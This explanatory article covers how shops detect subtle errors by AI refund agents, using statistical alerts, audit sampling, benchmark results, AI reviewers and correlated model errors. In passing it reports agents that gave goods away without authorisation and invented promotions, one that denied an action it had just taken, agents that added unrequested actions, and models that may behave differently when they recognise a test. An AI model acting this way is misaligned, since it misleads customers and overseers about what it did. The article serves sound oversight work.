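Refunds that the agent promises but never sends can be harder to find. If there are 100 a day, the number of payments falls from 7,000 to 6,900. That is about two standard deviations below normal, within the control chart's limits. A CUSUM for low values would usually detect the drop in about four days, unless 100 wrong approvals a day kept the total at 7,000.

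How the shop counts approvals also affects what the supervisor sees. If the software counts the agent's closing messages, these cases appear as approved refunds and the approval rate stays at 70%. Only the payment records show that the money never left. The customer expects a bank transfer to take several days, so she may not complain until the following week.

Some customers who are entitled to a refund never get a decision. In *τ³-Bench*, a set of tests from Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, voice agents often failed because they misheard a caller's name or email address and could not confirm the caller's identity. If a shop counts only the requests its software has decided, these calls don't affect the number of refusals or the approval rate.

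### Fabricated evidence

Most of the errors described so far look like normal refunds by accident. A fraudster can create the resemblance on purpose, because he supplies much of the record himself. He can photograph an intact lamp, use an image generator to add a crack and send the picture to the shop. If it is convincing, the software records a photo of visible damage, a recent order and a request for $36, just as it would for a lamp that really broke.

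The example shop receives 2,000 claims a day for damaged goods and approves 55% of them. Suppose 20 people a day each add a false claim with generated photos, and the software approves them all. The approval rate for damaged goods rises from 55% to 55.4%, less than half a standard deviation, and the number of claims rises by 1%. At the shop's average refund, the fraud costs $1,200 a day, or $438,000 a year.

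A detector for generated images would add a useful signal. If it caught 80% of the false photos and wrongly flagged 5% of the real ones, it would flag 16 false claims and 55 honest ones a day. About 23% of the flagged claims would be false, a far higher share than in a random sample, but most of the people flagged would still be telling the truth.

If a shop starts flagging images that lack a camera's usual file data, a fraudster can display an AI-generated picture on a screen and photograph it with a phone, so that the file comes from a real camera. Checking for repeated images catches people who reuse a photo, but an image generator can make a new one for every claim. A detector's past performance is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work once fraudsters know about it.

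### Agents tested on a written policy

In experiments, researchers know the right answer to each request, so they can count errors that a real shop would miss. The best-known tests of this kind began with *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which gave AI agents a written policy, a set of tools and a simulated customer played by another language model. The retail part has 115 tasks that use a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders.

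In one *τ-bench* task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order, so she wants whichever saves more. The agent has to tell her that the two options save $54.04 and $41.64, then return the bottle and refund the card she paid with. The right outcome can also be no refund. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes another *τ-bench* task, in which a customer wants to cancel an air purifier or, failing that, change it to the cheapest one and get the refund on his gift card. If the agent can do neither, he wants it to do nothing.

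A program grades each conversation by comparing the final database with the only correct result and checking that the replies contain the required information. Yao and colleagues also measured consistency by repeating the tasks. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. With n attempts and c successes, the estimate for one task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

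Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from c. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a success rate of 75%, but its pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. The score for the whole test is the average over all tasks.

GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, completed 61% of the retail tasks on average but succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than 25%. If it had a 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded all eight times on only 2% of them. It must therefore have handled some tasks reliably and failed others repeatedly. In a shop, repeated failures on one kind of request would be part of the baseline from the first day.

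Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed retail conversations in detail. They did not test any alerts, but the types of failure suggest how little an alert on volume or amount would have shown:

| Failure | Cases | Example | Likely effect on totals and amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong details or information | 20 | The agent exchanges a lamp for the wrong model | One exchange at an ordinary price |
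| Wrong decision | 9 | It exchanges one of two items, although the policy allows only one exchange per order | One exchange, as usual |
| Incomplete work | 7 | It corrects the address on one order and forgets the others | Fewer actions than the customer needed |

None of these errors would be likely to cause a large refund or a sudden rise in refund volume. Even if failures of the last type were common, they would reduce the number of actions.

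Another experiment by the same team suggests that an agent can handle most retail requests with common sense, without paying much attention to the rules. When the team removed the written policy, GPT-4o's score fell by only 4.4 percentage points on retail tasks, but by about 22 points on airline tasks, where the rules are more complicated. If a shop has one unusual rule, its agent could therefore handle nearly every request correctly but break that rule whenever it applies.

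### Scores in 2026

Newer versions of the tests cover telecom support, banking and phone calls. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, leading models now routinely complete more than 80% of the older retail, airline and telecom tasks. The other scores in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* and Sierra's *τ-voice*:

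| Tasks | Best score | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 99.1% | JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis |
| Airline | 80.0% | GPT-5.1, on 20 November 2026 | OpenRouter |
| Phone calls | 67% | xAI's Grok voice model, in April 2026 | Sierra |
| Banking | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max | Artificial Analysis |

OpenRouter uses the airline tasks mainly to compare companies that host the same models, so its figure may not be the highest a model can reach.

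The banking tasks are much harder than the retail ones. The agent has to search 698 documents for the relevant rules and then take steps such as opening a dispute, freezing a card and issuing a temporary credit, in the right order. When Sierra launched the test in March 2026, the best model completed 25.5% of the tasks on its first attempt and 9.3% on all four attempts. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Finding the rules was only part of the difficulty, because at launch, giving the model the right documents raised the score only to about 40%.

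Sierra also describes an error that might show up in totals. Many models take the correct actions and then add others the customer did not ask for, such as filing a fraud dispute when she only wanted a replacement card. If a refund agent added an unrequested refund in 1% of cases, the example shop would pay 100 more refunds a day. A CUSUM on refund volume would probably detect the increase within days if requests were otherwise steady.

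Even the better agents don't always give the same result twice. On a corrected set of airline tasks, Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists one agent with 83.1% accuracy and a score of 0.77 out of 1 for reaching the same outcome in repeated runs, and another with 80.8% accuracy and a score of 0.65. An inconsistent agent that is as likely to wrongly refuse a refund as to wrongly approve one could produce the offsetting errors described earlier.

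### Limits of the tests

The grading program has the same limitation as an alert, because it checks only what is in its data. The retail policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it returns an order. If the agent skips this step and the return is otherwise correct, the final database is the same and the agent passes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that passing may not be enough to show that the agent followed the policy.

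The answers used for grading can also be wrong. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* states that 24 of its 50 airline tasks have known problems, including incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies. An agent that followed the policy could fail such a task. Similarly, a repaired refund rule can trigger an alert when the baseline contains an old fault. Sierra released corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks in 2026, after outside audits by Amazon and others, so scores from before and after are not directly comparable.

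The scores also don't measure how often an agent would make mistakes in a real shop. Researchers chose many of the tasks for their difficulty, and a language model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which uses *τ-bench*, argues that such simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. A model that gets 80% on these tasks could do better on a simple return and worse with a customer who changes her story.

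Most of these tests also leave out fraud. According to *FraudBench* (2026), the banking tasks are meant to test whether agents complete legitimate requests. *FraudBench* instead tests banking agents against callers who try to obtain something unsafe. The agent may then need to refuse, refer the case to a person or leave a security check in place. A high score for helping honest customers gives little assurance that an agent will respond correctly to these callers.

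### An AI agent running a shop

In a less artificial experiment, the AI company Anthropic had an agent called Claudius run a store for a month. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Mismanages Store, Causes Financial Loss and Chaos*, an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the store lost more than $200. Claudius gave goods away without authorisation, invented promotions and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

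These were mistakes with sales, not refunds, but they show what alerts for large amounts or high volume could miss. A giveaway has a price of zero, so an alert for large amounts would miss it, though an alert for unusually low prices would catch it. A payment sent to an account that doesn't exist never appears among the store's receipts, so the store could find the error only by comparing the goods it handed over with the money it received. A loss of $200 over a month is about $7 a day, which even a small store could mistake for ordinary variation in sales.

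## Finding subtle errors by checking cases and outcomes

An audit sample can find subtle errors that alerts miss, because it includes randomly chosen decisions that raised no alert. The auditor judges whether each decision was right, which the approval rate doesn't measure.

When the example shop's agent swaps customers' evidence, it makes 200 wrong approvals and 200 wrong refusals a day, but the approval rate stays at 70%. These errors make up 4% of the day's decisions, so a random sample of 300 would include about 12 of them. The chance of the sample including none is about one in 200,000.

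The sample has to cover refusals as well as payments, or the auditor will see only half of this fault. She may also need more evidence than the software had. If the log contains only "left at front door", she can ask the courier for the driver's photo or phone the customer. Some cases will still be unclear, and she should record them as unclear, not correct. If six of 300 cases are unclear, the error rate in the sample could be up to two percentage points higher than the rate she counted.

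### How many cases to check

Suppose the auditor checks 300 random decisions and finds no errors. If 1% of all decisions were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The result therefore supports an error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same limit:

| Random cases, no errors found | Error rate is probably below | Wrong decisions a day that could remain | Audit time at five minutes each |
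|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 8 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 250 hours |

Noticing that the error rate has risen takes more work. Suppose the rate is normally 1%, and the shop wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5% (the test's power) while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. It needs about this many cases:

n = ((1.645 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

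Here p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one, and 1.645 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The answer is about 2,830 cases, which is 236 hours, or six weeks' work for one auditor. Detecting a doubling to 2% would take only about 800 cases.

The formula assumes the shop knows the old rate exactly. If the 1% is an estimate from an earlier sample of the same size, each sample needs about 6,100 cases.

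If the error rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, the system makes 50 more wrong decisions a day. If all of them are approvals, the approval rate rises from 70% to 70.5%, and a CUSUM chart can detect that in about nine days without anyone reviewing a case. The audit is worth doing when the extra errors are half approvals and half refusals, because the approval rate then stays the same and the chart can't detect them.

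Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, can detect much smaller changes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how it estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. An AI model labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in each policy area. By comparing one week with another, Pinterest can detect a change of 5% to 6.5% of an area's average, whereas the shop's rise from 1% to 1.5% is a change of 50%. Pinterest also tests for falls. If the shop did too, it would need about 3,540 cases instead of 2,830.

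### Checking more of the risky refunds

A random sample of 300 refunds contains only about 13 above $200, although such refunds make up 24% of the shop's refund value. The shop can deliberately audit more of them, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Each wrong refund in the sample then counts as one divided by its chance of selection:

| Refund size | Refunds that day | Audited | Found wrong | Refunds each audited one represents | Estimated wrong refunds |
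|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $200 | 310 | 100 | 8 | 3.1 | 25 |
| $200 or less | 6,690 | 200 | 2 | 33.5 | 67 |
| All | 7,000 | 300 | 10 | | 92 |

The weighted estimate of the error rate is 92 out of 7,000, or 1.3%, compared with 3.3% from dividing ten errors by 300 cases. If the wrong refunds are of average size for their group, the 25 large ones cost about $8,100 and the 67 small ones about $3,200, which justifies the extra attention to large refunds.

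The drawback is a less precise estimate of how many small refunds are wrong. With two errors found among the 200 checked, the true number could be anywhere from about eight to 240.

Pinterest weights its sample by the number of views and by a risk score from its existing safety models. The score affects only which items the AI model labels, not how it labels them. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, 0.5% of the items broke the rules. Using the score raised their share of the sample to 1.9% and narrowed the margin of error by about 46%. But when the team raised the score to the fourth power, the margin became 2.9 times wider than with the plain score. When risky items get too much weight, the estimate depends heavily on a few low-scoring items, each of which represents a very large number of others.

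A bad score does less harm in sampling than in an alert. When the team made the simulated score much less accurate, the margin of error grew by 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average. The estimate holds up only because every item has some chance of being selected. Subtle errors tend to have low scores, so a shop that left low-scoring refunds out of its sample would miss them.

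### Random checks at the Australian Taxation Office

After the refund fraud of 2021–22, the ATO started random checks to improve its two risk models dating from January 2022, one for identity crime and one for incorrect reporting. The checks began in November 2022, according to the ANAO. The ATO divided refunds into bands by risk score and picked cases at random from each selected band. Staff reviewed or audited these cases in the usual way, using a guide to the steps and a separate form to record what they learned.

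Such checks can reveal fraud that the strike rate leaves out, but only if they include low-scoring refunds. The ANAO does not say how far down the ATO's bands went. If the ATO checked only the higher bands, it would learn little about fraud that the models missed altogether.

The ATO planned to finish by August 2023 but fell eight months behind. It blamed a lack of staff, the complexity of the cases and the time case officers needed to become proficient. The *GST administration annual performance report 2023–24* announced that the ATO had completed its first comprehensive evaluation of the models, roughly two years after they went live. The announcement gives no figures for their accuracy. By then the ATO was designing improved models, so some findings may have described models it was about to replace.

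Without such figures, outsiders have only the results of targeted checks. The ATO's *GST administration annual performance report 2024–25* gives a strike rate of 79% for held refunds, down from 97% in 2021–22. The models may have become less accurate, the wave of fraud may have passed, or staff may have begun to check less suspicious cases. Random checks in the same bands every year would help distinguish these explanations.

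### What complaints, parcels and payments reveal later

Events after the decision also provide evidence about whether it was right, and the shop gets much of this evidence without auditing anything:

| Signal | Usual delay | What it can reveal | What it does not reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Hours to weeks | Wrong refusals, refunds that are too small | Undeserved refunds, and refusals that customers accept |
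| Appeals to the shop or tax office | Weeks to months | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals, and refusals that nobody contests |
| Chargebacks | Weeks to months | Wrong refusals, refunds that never arrived | Undeserved refunds, and purchases not made by card |
| Inspection of returned goods | Days to weeks | Empty boxes, wrong or damaged items | False claims for missing parcels, and most wrong refusals |
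| Matching promises to payments | Minutes to days | Unpaid refunds, duplicates, wrong amounts | Wrong decisions that the shop carried out correctly |

Complaints reveal more wrong refusals than wrong approvals because customers seldom report a refund they did not deserve. Suppose the example shop makes 100 wrong refusals and 100 wrong approvals a day. If 30% of the wrongly refused customers write in and 1% of the wrongly refunded ones report the mistake, the shop hears about 30 wrong refusals and one wrong approval. A manager who relied on these messages would probably set the software to approve more refunds.

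Pinterest has a similar problem with reports from its users. Dobi and colleagues found that the share of views going to forbidden content correlates only weakly with the number of confirmed reports. One reason they give is that some users don't report content they were looking for.

Reports by third parties are also incomplete. The ATO received 4,450 tip-offs about GST fraud in the two years to June 2023, but it estimates that more than 57,000 people took part in the refund fraud. That is about one tip-off for every 13 participants, and some tip-offs may have concerned the same person. The tip-offs still gave early warning, so a rise in reports is worth attention even when the reporting rate is low.

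Successful appeals give only a minimum count of wrong refusals. If 90 of the day's 3,000 refused customers appeal and 45 win, at least 45 refusals, or 1.5%, were wrong. The 50% success rate does not apply to all refusals, because customers with a good case are more likely to appeal.

To match promises to payments, a program reads the amount in the agent's closing message and compares it with the approval and the transfer. It should also look for payments that the agent denied making. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested AI agents on banking rules and found violations in 287 episodes. In 26.1% of these, two AI judges agreed that the agent had denied an action it had just carried out. Typically, the agent processed a credit withdrawal after the deadline and then told the customer that the withdrawal period had expired. At a shop, a program that searched only for unpaid promises would miss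 such a refund, and a supervisor reading the conversation would think the agent had refused it.

The shop can combine these signals with its audits. If it returns to each audit sample after three months and records any chargebacks against it, it will learn which errors the auditor missed.

### Test cases with known answers

Some rules apply so rarely that a random sample will probably not include them. If a rule affects one request in 2,000, a sample of 300 has only a 14% chance of containing any such case. The shop can instead send the agent invented requests for which the shop already knows the right answer. For example, a tester could order a final-sale lamp and ask for a refund, which the agent should refuse. If the agent breaks this rule one time in ten, 20 such tests have an 88% chance of revealing the fault.

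The tests should run through the same chat window and tools as real requests. Any refund they trigger should go to an account the shop owns, so that the test covers the payment too. The shop should leave test requests out of its totals.

The share of failed tests does not estimate the shop's overall error rate, because the tester chose the cases. Like the planted cases for reviewers, the tests miss new kinds of fault. Rao and colleagues note that some AI models have recognised when they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. Old requests with new names and order numbers are harder to recognise as tests than invented requests.

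Planted errors can test AI reviewers as well as human ones. *BabelJudge* (2026) starts with a correct record of an agent's work, damages it in one of nine ways and asks an AI judge which of the two versions is better. Among other things, it tests whether the judge notices that the agent gave a tool the wrong value, such as $63 instead of $36. An audit is harder than choosing between two versions because the auditor has no correct copy to compare.

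### AI models as auditors

An AI model can read every refund record, which no shop could afford to have people do. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest cut the cost of labelling by more than 90% by using an AI model instead of people.

Several tests have found that AI reviewers agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), two people and an AI judge decided whether software specifications met a list of criteria. The two people agreed on 89.6% of 852 judgments, and a single AI judgment agreed with a person on 89.9% on average. Using the majority verdict of nine AI judgments raised agreement slightly, from 91.3% to 92.4% with one person and from 88.5% to 89.7% with the other.

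Agreement can be a misleading measure when errors are rare. Suppose two auditors examine 1,000 refunds, each marks ten as wrong, and they have five of these in common. They agree on 990 refunds, or 99%, but on only half of the errors that each of them found. Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

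Chance agreement here is 98.02%, because both auditors pass nearly everything, so kappa is about 0.49 on a scale where one is perfect.

The gap between the two measures can be large. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared an AI judge with a program that checks whether an agent's answer rests on information it looked up. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 records, but kappa was only 0.09, because both returned "no" for most records and chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement. By contrast, *ClawTrack* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.85 between an AI judge and three experts who scored agents' individual steps, against 0.87 among the experts, though this result comes from only 50 steps.

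A shop needs two other figures more than either of these: the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer finds and the share of its flags that are correct. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), a test of shopping agents, calculates both by comparing AI judges with people on 700 pass-or-fail decisions.

How many errors an AI reviewer finds depends heavily on what it sees. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three AI judges the same texts with and without the source material. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of correct items it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the sources and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Without the sources, the most expensive judge did worse than the cheapest did with them, although it cost 10 to 17 times as much.

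For example, an AI assistant told a user that the passages it had found did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge given only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them included a price per square foot. A refund reviewer that sees only the conversation has the same difficulty noticing that a polite refusal is based on a misread policy.

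A refund reviewer should get the applicable rule, the order and the courier's entry rather than the whole policy manual. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of its ability to find errors. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the judge's performance by two to five percentage points. The tests used news summaries and answers to questions, and most of the team's numerical predictions failed, so the size of the effect may differ for refunds.

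False flags are the larger problem when the shop uses an AI reviewer to measure its error rate. Suppose 1% of decisions are wrong, and the reviewer catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the correct ones. It will flag 2.9% of all decisions, almost three times the true rate. If the shop knows both rates, it can correct the result:

true error rate = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

Here the reviewer flags a share r of the wrong decisions and a share f of the correct ones. This gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 1%. But if f rises unnoticed to 2.5%, perhaps because the supplier has updated the model, the formula gives almost 1.6%, and the shop would see an increase in errors even though the true error rate is still 1%.

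Pinterest guards against this by having people review a random part of each day's sample. When an estimate jumps, Pinterest relabels the same items and has experts examine the ones that most influence the estimate before accepting the change as real.

The example shop could let the same AI reviewer read the 2,830 random cases and have people audit every case it flags, plus 200 of the cases it passes. With an error rate of 1%, the reviewer would flag about 81 cases, 25 of them truly wrong. The audit would take about 23 hours instead of 236 and find nearly all the errors. But the shop would learn less about the error rate. If people found nothing wrong in the 200 passed cases, up to 41 of the 2,749 cases the reviewer passed could still be wrong, so the rate could be anywhere from about 0.9% to 2.3%.

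### When the reviewer shares the agent's mistakes

An AI reviewer is most useful if its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. Suppose the policy allows refunds only for "unopened" goods, and the agent accepts a kettle that the customer took out of its box but never used. A reviewer that interprets "unopened" the same way will approve the refund. If the agent makes 100 errors a day and the reviewer independently misses 10%, ten remain. But if half of the errors come from misreadings the two share, the reviewer misses all 50 of those and five of the others.

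There is good evidence that language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to give the same wrong answers, especially if they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Using a better model both to decide refunds and to review those decisions may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder for the reviewer to catch.

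Choosing an AI reviewer from another developer helps only partly. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 models in five families. Mixing families made errors less correlated but did not remove the shared blind spot. Reading the models' internal states instead of their answers cut the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the readings were more accurate, not more independent. In these tests, both models judged the same fixed claims. The researchers note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output, as an AI reviewer of refund decisions would.

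A different type of software may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that both made errors on the same cases. Some of these shared "errors" may instead reflect disagreement among the human graders or an unwritten convention they followed. In a shop, that would be a reason to define "unopened" in the refund policy.

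The shop can measure the problem by having people audit a random sample of the cases that the AI reviewer passed. If the reviewer also gets evidence that the agent did not have, such as the warehouse's inspection, it should catch errors that a second reading of the same record would miss.

### How reliable are human auditors?

Auditors make mistakes too, so their judgment may not be right. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students watched recordings of agents using phone apps and decided whether each agent had completed its task. Two students agreed 88.4% of the time. If two refund auditors disagreed on 12% of cases, they could not reliably measure an error rate of 1%.

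How much reviewers agree depends on the question they are asked. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated AI responses to management problems from one to five. The average correlation between two experts was only 0.158, where one would mean identical rankings. An audit form should therefore ask questions that leave less room for opinion, such as "Was the item on the final-sale list?" and "How many days after delivery did the customer ask?", rather than whether the agent handled the case well.

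The usual safeguard is double review. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of software that uses AI, two reviewers labelled items without seeing each other's answers, and a third settled every disagreement after reading both their reasons. The team made 17,428 judgments in the main stages, and the third reviewer resolved 604 disagreements. For some steps, the reviewers also worked without access to the program's code, so the code could not influence what they expected the program to do. Refund auditors can decide a case from the policy and the evidence before they see the software's decision, which should reduce automation bias.

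Double review takes twice as long, and the shop could use that time to audit more cases. Suppose one auditor finds 80% of errors, and two working independently find 96% between them. In 50 hours they can check 300 cases twice or 600 cases once. If they find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.04% with double review and 0.62% with single review. The larger sample gives the tighter limit, but the shop can calculate it only if it knows that auditors find 80% of errors.

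Having two auditors review some of the same cases provides that figure. Suppose that over several months each finds 20 real errors, including 16 that both find. Each has found 16 of the other's 20, or 80%. The estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16, or 25 errors, of which the two together found 24. This calculation assumes that the auditors miss different things. If both learned the same mistaken reading of the policy from the same trainer, they will miss the same errors and the estimate will be too low.
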